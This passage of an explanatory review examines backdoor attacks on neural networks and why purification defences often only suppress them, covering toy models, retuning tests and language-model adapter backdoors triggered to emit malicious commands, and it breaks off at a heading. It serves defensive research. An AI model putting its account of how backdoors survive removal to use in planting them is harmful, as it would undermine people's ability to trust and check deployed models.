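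The experiment by Zhang and colleagues fills part of this gap, since their second stage used only clean pictures and the backdoor survived. The opposite order is harder to test. If every picture in the backdoor stage had the label "aeroplane", the network could fit them all by always answering "aeroplane", without detecting the patch. The backdoor stage therefore needs some clean pictures, so that the network has to detect the patch. Zhu and colleagues included about 4,500 clean pictures alongside 5,000 poisoned ones, which was enough to keep training the network on the ordinary task as well.

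### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues studied 14 attacks and 12 defences to find out why defences work on some backdoors but not others. They proposed that two properties explain much of the difference.

Orthogonality is the angle between the gradients of the clean and backdoor tasks. To measure it, they run a batch of 1,024 clean pictures and a batch of triggered ones through the model, average the gradient of the training loss over each batch, and compute the angle between the two averages. At 90 degrees, the tasks wouldn't interfere on average. They count about 70 degrees as orthogonal for a deep network, although its cosine, 0.34, still indicates some overlap.

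Linearity measures how closely the backdoor resembles a linear function inside the network. Zhang and colleagues identify the neurons that respond most to poisoned pictures, add random noise to their inputs, and measure how well a linear regression predicts the change in each layer's output. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. They argue that a strong trigger pushes neurons to large values, where the usual activation functions are linear, so a flat boundary can separate triggered from ordinary inputs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists this work among analyses that don't give bounds on attack success, so the theory doesn't predict how well a given attack will work.

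The table shows both scores for eight attacks on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs and the ASR remaining after four defences. Fine-pruning and ANP remove neurons, while Zhang and colleagues class NAD and SEAM as unlearning methods. LIRA adds invisible noise from a trained generator, the Instagram attack applies a photo filter, and the composite attack uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger.

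| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after Fine-pruning | After NAD | After ANP | After SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| LIRA | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4% | 100.0% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.9% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Instagram | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
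| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

BadNets and the composite attack fit the theory well, but the attacks in the middle of the table don't. LIRA scores high on both properties and still survived two of the defences. All four defences removed the Instagram backdoor, even though its angle is nearly as small as Refool's. Zhang and colleagues call the link between the scores and the results a "noteworthy correlation", but a defender couldn't use it to predict much about a particular attack.

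Zhu and colleagues cite this work and describe SIG as a low-orthogonality attack. But SIG's angle rose from 59 degrees after 10 epochs to 72 degrees by the end, which counts as orthogonal, while its linearity stayed low. Narcissus, which they put in the same group, wasn't among the 14 attacks.

Experiments that change the angle while keeping the same trigger are more convincing. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained the patch backdoor with less confident target labels. The angle fell from 79 to 66 degrees, and the ASR after Fine-pruning rose from 3.7% to 13.8%. In another, they made the patch work only on pictures from one chosen class, which forces the backdoor to use features of that class. The angle fell to about 50 degrees in all three versions they tried, but the ASR after Fine-pruning was 50% in one and only 7% and 9% in the others. Overlap seems to make a backdoor harder to remove,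 but other things matter too.

Even a large angle doesn't show that the assumption in the derivation holds. That assumption covers the score of every clean picture and the whole change in the weights, but Zhang and colleagues compare two averages. Those averages can be at right angles even if the directions for many individual pictures are not.

### When clean and backdoor features overlap

Suppose the backdoor in the toy network raises the first weight by 2 and the second by 3. The stamped ship's cat score rises by 5, as before, but the ordinary ship's cat score now rises by 2. This might not affect the model's accuracy, because a ship image whose ship score was 3 points above its cat score will still be classified as a ship.

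Unlearning can still meet the definition. Lowering the weights by 2 and 3 restores the clean model's weights, so the purified model matches the clean model on both pictures. This change is parallel and opposite to the backdoor, as Proposition 1 requires, but it isn't orthogonal to the clean task because it lowers the ordinary ship's cat score by 2.

If the defender required the change to be orthogonal to the clean task, she would have to leave the first weight alone and lower the second by 5. The stamped ship's score would be right, but the ordinary ship's would stay 2 points too high, so the model would fail the definition. When the tasks overlap, no change in the weights can be both parallel to the backdoor and orthogonal to the clean task. The derived conditions therefore contradict each other, even though the clean model's weights still meet the definition.

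Unlearning should cancel whatever drift the backdoor caused in the model's outputs on clean pictures, just as it does on triggered ones. It is a mistake to assume that the backdoor left the clean outputs unchanged. Cancelling this drift is much harder than keeping the backdoored model's clean outputs fixed, because a defender can compare those outputs before and after unlearning but has never seen the ones she would need to restore. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough overlap may defeat their defence.

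### BI-BAU

Zhu and colleagues call their defence Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU). Blind inversion means recovering a hidden input from an observed result when the process connecting them is also unknown. Here, the result is a picture's true label, the hidden input is an altered picture that meets Proposition 2, and the unknown process is the clean model.

BI-BAU follows the pattern of the Expectation-Maximization algorithm, which statisticians often use for problems with two unknowns that depend on each other. The algorithm estimates the first unknown from the current guess at the second, then updates the second, and repeats. In its inner step, BI-BAU keeps the model fixed and searches for altered pictures that act like triggered ones. In its outer step, it trains the model to give those pictures their true labels. The full Expectation-Maximization algorithm would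 work with a whole probability distribution over altered pictures, while BI-BAU searches for specific examples, so the statistical theory is more a motivation for the method than an exact description of it.

The inner search maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}}=-\ell_{ce}\big(f_b(\tilde x),t\big)-\lambda_1\ell_{kd}+\lambda_2\ell_{prior}$$

Here $\ell_{ce}$ is cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the model gives the stated label a high probability. The search takes 20 steps and can change each pixel by at most 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. A white patch on a dark picture changes pixels far more, so BI-BAU usually can't rebuild such a trigger. It depends instead on finding smaller changes that produce a similar effect inside the network.

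The outer step minimises the ordinary loss on clean pictures plus

$$\mathcal L_{\text{out}}=\ell_{ce}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\gamma_1\ell_{inv\text{-}ewc}+\gamma_2\ell_{ewc}$$

where $f_\theta$ is the current model, partway through purification. Its first term does the actual unlearning. The other terms in the two steps represent the derived conditions, mostly with stand-ins for things the defender doesn't have.

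| Term | Purpose | Condition | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_{ce}(f_b(\tilde x),t)$ | Make the altered picture set off the backdoor | Proposition 2: the backdoored model answers $t$ | None, if she knows the target label |
| $\ell_{kd}$ | Keep the altered picture recognisable | Proposition 2: the clean model answers $y$ | The current model replaces the clean model |
| $\ell_{prior}$, first part | Shift the picture's features in the backdoor's direction | Proposition 1: parallel to the backdoor | The final layer replaces all the weights, and the current model replaces the clean model |
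| $\ell_{prior}$, second part | Control how much of the ordinary content is lost | Proposition 1: orthogonal to the clean task | The picture's own features replace the clean task's gradient |
| $\ell_{inv\text{-}ewc}$ | Move the weights that matter for altered pictures | Proposition 1: parallel to the backdoor | Altered pictures replace triggered ones |
| $\ell_{ewc}$ | Protect the weights that matter for clean pictures | Proposition 1: orthogonal to the clean task | The current model replaces the clean model |

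Using the current model in place of the clean one causes a problem at the start, when the current model is still the backdoored one. The first inner term then favours pictures this model labels $t$, while 80% of $\ell_{kd}$ favours pictures it labels $y$. With Zhu and colleagues' weights, and ignoring the other terms, the best compromise is a borderline picture to which the model assigns a probability of 56% for $t$ and 44% for $y$. A picture can properly satisfy both terms only after the current model has moved away from the backdoored one.

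The remaining 20% of $\ell_{kd}$ comes from knowledge distillation, a technique for making one model imitate another. It compares the current model's probabilities for the altered picture with the backdoored model's probabilities for the original. This is reasonable because the backdoored model is mostly reliable on ordinary pictures.

The formula for $\ell_{prior}$ is

$$\ell_{prior}=\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\,w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\big(\beta+k\tfrac{\pi}{2}\big)$$

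The features $z(x)$ are the values that enter the final layer, and $w_b$ and $w$ are that layer's weights in the backdoored and current models. In a linear final layer, the gradient of a score with respect to its weights is $z(x)$. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the shift in features as a stand-in for the gradient of the unlearning task, and $w_b-w$ for the direction of the backdoor.

At the start, $w$ equals $w_b$, so the first part of this term is zero and cannot guide the search. Later, $w_b-w$ reflects how the final layer has changed so far, whatever the cause, so it resembles the backdoor's direction only if purification is already removing the backdoor.

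The second part depends on the angle $\beta$ between the shift in features and the original features, and is highest when $\beta = 180^\circ - 90^\circ k$. With $k=1$, it is highest for a shift at right angles to the picture's features, as the orthogonality condition requires, and with $k=0$, for a shift that directly opposes them, which sacrifices the picture's content. When Zhu and colleagues raised $k$ from 0 to 1, clean accuracy improved, but the ASR tended to rise too.

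In the outer step, $\ell_{ewc}$ comes from elastic weight consolidation, an established method for preventing forgetting:

$$\ell_{ewc}=(\theta_b-\theta)^{\top}F_c\,(\theta_b-\theta)$$

The matrix $F_c$ measures how strongly the model's probabilities on clean pictures respond to changes in the weights. The term is roughly the average squared change in those log-probabilities since purification began. Zhu and colleagues introduce the term by substituting the current weights for the unknown clean ones. It still closely matches the sound form of the orthogonality condition, that unlearning shouldn't change outputs on clean pictures. The substitution does little harm here, as long as the backdoor didn't change those outputs either.

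The opposite term, $\ell_{inv\text{-}ewc}$, is the reciprocal of 1 plus a similar expression for altered pictures. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the weights move in directions that affect those pictures. Because the expression is a square, the term shrinks equally whether the weights move towards the backdoor or away from it. Only the training on true labels steers them away. The term also keeps shrinking as the weights move past those of the clean model, though more and more slowly.

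Despite these weaknesses, the terms for aligning with the backdoor seem to matter. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four attacks without the first feature term mentioned above, the angle term and $\ell_{inv\text{-}ewc}$. Brief retraining on a few triggered pictures then restored the ASR to 75% on average, compared with 5.5% for the full method.

If the defender doesn't know the target label, BI-BAU searches for altered pictures that the backdoored model gives any wrong label, instead of those it labels $t$. The rest of the method stays the same. This change weakens the link to Proposition 2, since the backdoored model can mislabel a picture for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

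The settings also depend on the attack, which is a more serious difficulty. Zhu and colleagues use $k=0.8$ for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks. These values give preferred angles of 108, 144 and 162 degrees, none of which is exactly orthogonal. For the attacks they consider low in orthogonality or linearity, they also cut the weight on $\ell_{ewc}$ from 1 to 0.01 and use a learning rate five times as high. The defender doesn't know which attack she faces, so she has no direct way to choose the settings.

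## Can a model satisfy the definition and still hide a backdoor?

A model can satisfy the definition and still hide a backdoor, because the definition compares a purified model with a clean one only by their outputs on two sets of pictures. A backdoor can survive by responding to pictures outside both sets. It can also remain in the weights without affecting any output until further training reactivates it. Better settings for BI-BAU wouldn't solve either problem, since both can remain even when a defence reduces the drift on the two sets to exactly zero.

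### What the definition leaves out

Suppose an attacker plants two backdoors in one model, one triggered by a white patch and the other by faint stripes. A researcher who knows only about the patch builds $X_b$, the set of triggered pictures, from patched pictures. If a defence removes the patch backdoor perfectly but leaves the stripe backdoor intact, the purified model still meets both conditions of the definition, because they cover only the backdoor represented in $X_b$.

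A single backdoor can cause the same problem, because a network usually responds to a range of patterns around the trigger it learned, as Adaptive-Patch shows. Some reactivation attacks add small changes to triggered pictures, which also puts them outside $X_b$.

The definition doesn't cover the network's inner activations either, so two models can meet it while computing the same scores in quite different ways. It also doesn't cover later training, which matters because Zhu and colleagues assume that users will often fine-tune a purified model for their own tasks.

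### The gap in the proof

According to the proof of Proposition 1, unlearning exactly reverses the backdoor's change to the weights. The purified model would then have the same weights as the clean model ($\theta_u=\theta_c$), which seems to rule out a hidden backdoor.

But equal outputs on a limited set of pictures don't require equal weights. Write $r=\theta_u-\theta_c$ for whatever difference in the weights remains after purification. Under the NTK approximation, zero drift on both sets means only that

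$$\nabla f_0(x)\cdot r=0\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X_c \text{ and } X_b$$

Setting $r$ to zero satisfies this, and so does any other $r$ orthogonal to all of those gradients. Exact reversal is therefore sufficient but not necessary for zero drift, although Zhu and colleagues present their conditions as necessary.

The definition leaves the weights a lot of freedom to change. ResNet-18, for example, has about 11 million weights. If the two sets together contain 50,000 pictures, with ten scores each, the definition imposes at most 500,000 equations on those weights. In the linear theory, that leaves more than 10 million independent directions in which the weights could change without altering any score on those pictures. Most of these directions are probably harmless, because moving along them would barely change the scores on any picture that anyone would use. But nothing in the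 proof implies that all of them are harmless.

Unlearning does restore the clean weights in one special case, when the backdoor training and the unlearning both use plain gradient descent and only pictures from $X_c$ and $X_b$. Plain gradient descent can move the weights only along combinations of the gradients of the pictures it trains on, so $r$ is a combination of those gradients. Since $r$ is also at right angles to every one of them, it must be zero.

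Exact purification, which fine-tunes on the true triggered pictures with their correct labels, comes closest to this case. A real defender has to train on substitutes for the trigger or disable neurons, and either can push the weights in directions that the two sets don't cover. Even exact purification loses the guarantee if the defender freezes some weights or uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

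### A model with three weights

Adding a third weight to the earlier toy network shows what can go wrong. The model multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the picture's gradient and adds the results to get the cat score. It answers "cat" when the score is above 0.5. The clean model's weights are (1, 0, 0).

An ordinary picture of a cat has the gradient (1, 0, 0), so the clean model scores it 1. The trigger is two patches, one in the top left corner and one in the bottom right. The second weight responds to the top patch and the third to the bottom one. A ship with both patches has the gradient (0, 1, 1), and the clean model scores it 0. The backdoor raises the second and third weights by 1 each, so the weights become (1, 1, 1) and the stamped ship scores 2.

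Now suppose the defender somehow has the real trigger. She trains on the stamped ship with the third weight frozen until the ship's cat score is 0 again. The whole correction has to come from the second weight, which falls from 1 to −1. The purified model has the weights (1, −1, 1).

| Picture | Gradient | Clean model | Backdoored model | Purified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
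| Ship with both patches | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ship with the bottom patch only | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship with the top patch only | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The purified model matches the clean one on the ordinary cat and on the ship with both patches, so it meets the definition. But an attacker who uses only the bottom patch still gets a score of 1, the same as before purification, and the model answers "cat". Purification has only made the top patch count against "cat", which cancels the effect of the bottom patch when both are present.

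If the defender had let all three weights change, training on the stamped ship would have lowered the second and third by 1 each and restored (1, 0, 0). But freezing part of a network is common. When Zhu and colleagues extend BI-BAU to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, they update only the part that processes pictures. Any change that a backdoor had made to the part that processes text would remain.

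### Relearning speed in the linear theory

A common test for a leftover backdoor is to retrain the purified model briefly on a few triggered pictures and see whether it relearns the backdoor faster than a clean model learns it. In the linear theory behind Proposition 1, this method can't detect a leftover backdoor if the purified model's outputs match the clean model's on the pictures used in the test.

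Write $g(x)$ for the fixed gradient of picture $x$. One step of gradient descent on the retuning pictures $x_i$, with labels $y_i$, learning rate $\eta$ and a squared-error loss, changes the weights by

$$-\eta\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,g(x_i)$$

and therefore changes the output on any picture $x$ by

$$-\eta\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\;g(x)\cdot g(x_i)$$

These formulas contain the labels, the fixed gradients and the model's outputs on the retuning pictures, and the weights appear only through those outputs. If the purified and clean models start with the same outputs on the retuning pictures, the first step changes their weights by the same amount. Their outputs on those pictures then stay equal, so every later step is the same too. If the two models also start with equal outputs on the test pictures, their attack success rates rise together at every step.

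The three-weight model behaves this way. Retuning the clean and purified versions on the ship with both patches, with a desired cat score of 2 and a learning rate of 0.25, raises the score in both from 0 to 1 after one step and to 1.5 after two. The purified version has a working one-patch backdoor the whole time, but the retuning test doesn't detect it.

Under this theory, a purified model can relearn faster than a clean one only if their outputs already differed on some of the retuning or test pictures. In real networks, the cause could also be a difference in gradients, because gradients change during training and two networks can give the same outputs while having different gradients. The theory cannot represent this because it uses the untrained network's gradients for every later model.

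### When the gradients can change

The simplest network with this property multiplies two weights. Let $a$ be how strongly a detector responds to the patch, and let $b$ be how strongly the detector's signal raises the cat score. A patched ship then has a cat score of $ab$. The gradient of this score with respect to each weight is the current value of the other weight.

Suppose the backdoored model has $a=2$ and $b=1$, which gives a score of 2. The defender trains on patched ships in small steps until the score reaches 0. Each step lowers $a$ in proportion to $b$ and $b$ in proportion to $a$, which keeps $a^2-b^2$ at 3. Training therefore cuts the detector's connection to the output ($b=0$) but leaves the detector with most of its strength ($a=\sqrt3$, about 1.73).

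By comparison, consider a clean model with $b=0$ and a very weak detector, $a=0.1$, left over from its random start. Both models give every picture a cat score of 0, with or without a patch, so we could not tell them apart with any choice of $X_c$ and $X_b$, however large.

Retraining reveals a difference between the purified model and the clean model at the first step. With a desired score of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, that step raises the purified model's score to 0.6 and the clean model's to 0.002. The purified model's score passes 1 after two steps, and the clean model's does so after 18.

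The numbers are invented, and a real network has many more ways to remove a detector. But the example shows that ordinary training can leave a detector in place even when the defender has the true trigger. It also shows that the two ways of hiding a backdoor pose different dangers. An attacker can use the surviving patch in the three-weight model immediately, but he can't use the disconnected detector until someone trains the model further on data that rewards it.

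### Matching a clean model's outputs in practice

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question with language models, though they removed skills rather than backdoors. Their reference model has both a skill to keep and a skill to remove, so it corresponds to the backdoored model in the definition. Their oracle has the same design but was never trained on the unwanted skill, so it corresponds to the clean model.

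| | Language test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Size of the models | About 100 million weights | About 300 million weights |
| Reference model's training data | English and Korean text in equal parts | All four operations, mixed with English text |
| Oracle's training data | English text | Addition and subtraction, mixed with English text |

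They then trained the reference model to copy the oracle's outputs on material for both the wanted and the unwanted skill. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training minimised the KL divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. It fell close to zero. Any real defender is in a worse position, since she has no clean model to copy.

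As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a second student from random weights to copy the same oracle. They then retrained both students and the oracle on the unwanted skill for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language test. They repeated the retraining with ten learning rates and compared the models at the rate that worked best for an attacker.

The student that started as the reference model relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle did at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's speed. Lee and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the speed-up.

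Either of the two explanations for fast relearning could apply here. The student didn't match the oracle exactly, and KL divergence gives little weight to differences in unlikely tokens. Suppose the oracle gives some Korean token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in 100,000. This tenfold difference adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. The student could therefore keep a slight tendency towards Korean that has almost no effect on the divergence.

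The approximate match is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The control, a random-start student, copied the same oracle with the same loss and data, so its match was also approximate, yet it didn't relearn quickly. The main difference between the students was their starting weights. Most likely, the first student kept much of its internal processing for Korean and learned to stop it from affecting the output, which would give it different gradients from the oracle. The experiment doesn't measure those gradients, so this remains an inference.

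It is also uncertain how far the result carries over to backdoors, because Korean made up half of the reference model's training data and handling a language takes far more machinery than detecting a patch. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* reports that exactly purified models keep a low ASR after brief retuning, even though exact purification also works only by training on outputs. Output training therefore doesn't always leave a backdoor that is easy to revive. The safest conclusion is that matching outputs doesn't guarantee removal.

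### Why a fresh student behaves differently

A student with random weights starts with no knowledge of Korean. It learns only from the oracle's outputs, which contain little knowledge of Korean because the oracle never learned it. The student that started as the reference model could already process Korean, and to match the oracle it only had to stop showing this ability in its answers. Gradient descent tends to make small changes that are enough to lower the loss, as it did when it cut the detector's connection in the two-weight network.

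A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with models unlearned by ordinary methods, which relearn quickly. In the arithmetic test, one such method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%. They then trained a student, starting from random weights, to copy each of these models. The students relearned much more slowly than the models they copied, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Each student behaved like the model it copied before retraining, so behaviour can't explain the difference in speed.

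In a further test, they damaged the old weights by varying amounts before the copying began:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which keeps the old weights, to 1, which discards them. As $\alpha$ rose, the repaired model resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a visible difference in the language test, while the arithmetic test needed at least 0.55. We would expect this steady relationship if the old weights still contain the hidden skill. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as training from scratch on filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power.

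The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger and more realistic model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. It still slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

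A backdoor defender would face the same difficulty, since she has too few clean pictures to train a good model from random weights. A large supply of unlabelled pictures might help, because she could train a new model to copy the purified model's outputs on them. Lee and colleagues didn't test backdoors, however.

### In defence of the definition

Zhu and colleagues offer the definition as a target to approximate, and their experiments test more than its two conditions. They retrain purified models on triggered pictures, attack them with small changes to the input, and compare their inner activations with the backdoored model's. They presumably ran these extra tests because they don't consider matching outputs enough.

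Defining success by outputs is more sensible than these examples may suggest. Requiring the purified model to match the clean model's weights instead would be far too strict, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes.

Comparing outputs is the right approach for the attacker Zhu and colleagues consider, who can't see or change the purified model's weights and can only submit pictures and observe the answers. If a purified model gave the same outputs as a clean one on every possible picture, it would be exactly as safe against this attacker. The weakness is that the definition compares outputs on only a single poisoned dataset, while the attacker can submit any picture.

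A wider $X_b$ would make the definition stricter. Adding the ship with only the bottom patch would make the three-weight model fail, because only the clean weights match the clean model on all three pictures. For a real network, a researcher could include parts of the trigger, weaker and stronger versions, different positions and small random changes. She couldn't cover every variant, but each one she added would rule out some of the directions in which a backdoor could hide.

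Testing the model on any set of pictures cannot reveal a disconnected detector. Ruling one out requires a condition on later training, for instance that the purified model learn the backdoor no faster than a clean model would. In the two-weight network, the sum $a^2+b^2$ determines how quickly the cat score responds to retraining. This sum is 3 in the purified model and 0.01 in the clean one. A definition that compared such quantities as well as outputs would distinguish the two models without retraining, but the linear theory that Zhu and colleagues use assumes these quantities are equal in both models.

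## How can a test tell a removed backdoor from a suppressed one?

A reactivation test uses a modest amount of retraining or perturbation to try to bring back the backdoor in a purified model, then does the same to a clean model. If the backdoor returns in the purified model but hardly appears in the clean one, purification probably left part of it in place. Brief retraining on triggered pictures, called retuning, can reveal a disconnected detector. Perturbation slightly changes the triggered pictures without changing the weights, and can reveal a backdoor that still responds to patterns close to the original trigger.

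Some attackers may rely on a dormant period. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes backdoors that stay inactive, even when the trigger is present, until the model's owner fine-tunes the model on ordinary data.

### Why the test needs a clean model

A rise in the ASR is weak evidence by itself that the backdoor was only suppressed. A clean model will also learn a backdoor if it trains on enough triggered pictures, and Qi and colleagues needed only 150. Small computed changes to a picture can also make almost any image classifier err, even one that never had a backdoor. Measuring how much of the rise comes from these causes requires running the same test on a clean model.

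The result also depends on how many steps we train for. In the two-weight network, the purified model learned the backdoor in two steps and the clean model in 18, so the test can tell them apart only if we stop after 2 to 17 steps. If we stop sooner, neither model seems to have a backdoor, and if we stop later, both do.

If the purified model's ASR rises well above the clean model's, that is therefore good evidence that some of the backdoor remains. Passing the test is weaker evidence of removal, because it covers only the number of pictures, the training time and the perturbation size that the researcher tried. A somewhat larger effort might still reveal a difference between the two models.

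### The retuning attack

Min, Qin and colleagues applied this test to backdoor purification in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They call it the retuning attack and credit it to earlier work, including research on machine unlearning. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned each purified model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger and the target label, and the rest were ordinary images, which kept clean accuracy from falling. The original training set contained 2,500 poisoned images, so the test used less than 1% as many as the attacker had.

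The tested defences were ANP, I-BAU, BTI-DBF, FT-SAM and FST. The last two fine-tune the model on clean images. FT-SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, and FST resets the final layer and pushes the features away from their old values.

Exact purification served as a second control, alongside a clean model. It starts from the same backdoored model as the other defences, so it shows whether a network that once had a backdoor will always relearn it quickly.

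The table gives the ASR for a ResNet-18 after retuning, and each heading gives the number of triggered pictures used. Before retuning, every ASR was below 6%. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack.

| Model | BadNets (5) | Blended (1) | ISSBA (10) | Label-consistent (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
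| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Both controls stayed low, and all five defences failed by a wide margin. Min and colleagues report that, averaged over all their experiments, the ASR recovered to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. FST's result fits the idea of a disconnected detector especially well, because resetting the final layer breaks the link between the detector and the output but does little to remove the detector from the earlier layers.

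Not every model failed. On a larger network, ResNet-50, I-BAU's ASR for BadNets rose to only 17.9%, against 4.1% for the clean model. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 5%, ANP's model for the Blended attack passed, with an ASR of 0.8% after retuning, below the clean model's 2.8%. However, that test used a single triggered picture.

### How much effort to make

Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered pictures small because ten BadNets pictures, instead of five, would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly. Their statement that a clean model can't learn a backdoor in this test is therefore true only for the small number of pictures they chose. That number also varies between triggers, so a defence's figures of 55% on Blended and 100% on BadNets don't show that it removed more of the Blended backdoor. Each figure should be compared with the clean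 model's figure for the same trigger.

An experiment on language models shows how quickly the difference can disappear. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. Their backdoor made the model answer with a malicious command when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They purified the adapter by removing the main direction in which the trigger shifts its output, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to zero. Then they fine-tuned the purified model on five poisoned examples and did the same to the original model without any adapter.

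After one epoch, the ASR was 100% in the purified model and 0% in the clean one. After two epochs, it was 100% in both, so a researcher who measured only then would have missed that the purified model relearned the backdoor in half the time.

Fu and Gao then removed more directions, one round at a time. The ASR after one epoch of retuning fell steadily over the rounds, but the ASR after two epochs stayed at 100%.

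| Rounds of removal | Trigger's effect on the adapter's output that remains | ASR after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 4 | 23% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% |

These percentages come from only 12 prompts, so 8.3% is a single prompt. The trend is still clear, and it suggests that a model relearns a backdoor faster when more of it remains.

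Two further checks support this. When Fu and Gao scrambled the directions of the poisoned adapter's changes but kept their overall size, the model relearned no faster than the clean one. When they added enough random noise to more than double the size of the changes but left the trigger's direction intact, the ASR returned to 100% in one epoch. Relearning was faster because the trigger's direction survived, not because of how far the weights were from the clean model's.

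The ASR can also miss a small remnant of the backdoor. After six rounds, the purified model matched the clean model's ASR of 0%, but its loss on the five poisoned examples during the first epoch was 1.98, compared with 2.27 for the clean model. Several other versions with no working backdoor pathway had losses between 2.21 and 2.37. The purified model was probably still learning the backdoor slightly faster, though not fast enough to change any of its 12 answers. Comparing losses, or at least measuring the ASR after every epoch, is more sensitive than measuring the ASR once at the end.

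A test can also avoid depending on one level of effort by trying many. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, by retuning defended versions on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Two pruning defences returned to a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR rose much more slowly under the paper's new defence, OrthoPurify. The paper concludes that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But it compared OrthoPurify only with an undefended model and the two pruned ones, which shows that OrthoPurify removes more than pruning does. To find out whether anything is left, the same test would have to be run on a model that never had the backdoor.

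### Which clean model to use

The clean model in Fu and Gao's main comparison had no adapter. They also retuned a model whose harmless adapter had been trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions. After two epochs its ASR was only 42%, compared with 100% for the model without an adapter, so ordinary training had made the backdoor harder to learn.

So the choice of control can determine the result. A purified model with an ASR of 70% after two epochs would look more resistant than one control and less resistant than the other. The harmless adapter is the closer match to the clean model in the definition, because both have learned the ordinary task.

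A model can also resist retuning for reasons unrelated to removal. Fu and Gao improved their defence by adding directions taken from a harmless adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts, the attack success rate after two epochs of retuning was 43%, compared with 100% when they only removed directions. The harmless adapter itself had about the same rate, 43%. The added directions make the model safer, but they work by opposing the new poisoned training, so the improvement isn't evidence that less of the old backdoor remains.

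### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain why most purified models relapse, Min and colleagues looked at the models that lie between the backdoored one and the purified one. Write $W_0$ for the backdoored model's weights and $W_1$ for the purified model's. Each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the two:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

The method comes from research on linear mode connectivity, the property that the error stays low all along the straight line between two trained networks. Here the error is the share of triggered pictures that do not get the target label, so a high error is good.

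With exact purification, the backdoor returned only when more than 80% of the blend came from the backdoored model. With the other defences, the ASR had already recovered by more than 20 percentage points when the backdoored model's share was a little over half, a point at which the ASR for exact purification was still at most 2%. Min and colleagues conclude that most defences stop as soon as the ASR is low, which leaves the model where a little training can bring the backdoor back.

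The two-weight network behaves the same way. If we blend the purified model with the backdoored one, the cat score passes 1 when the backdoored share reaches 53%, compared with 70% if we start from the clean model.

This explanation is only partly satisfying. The straight line is one of many routes, and retuning need not follow it. The explanation also nearly restates the result, since a model that relearns the backdoor easily must be close to the backdoored model in some sense. Better evidence comes from trying to lengthen the path and checking whether the backdoor becomes harder to revive.

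### Path-aware minimisation

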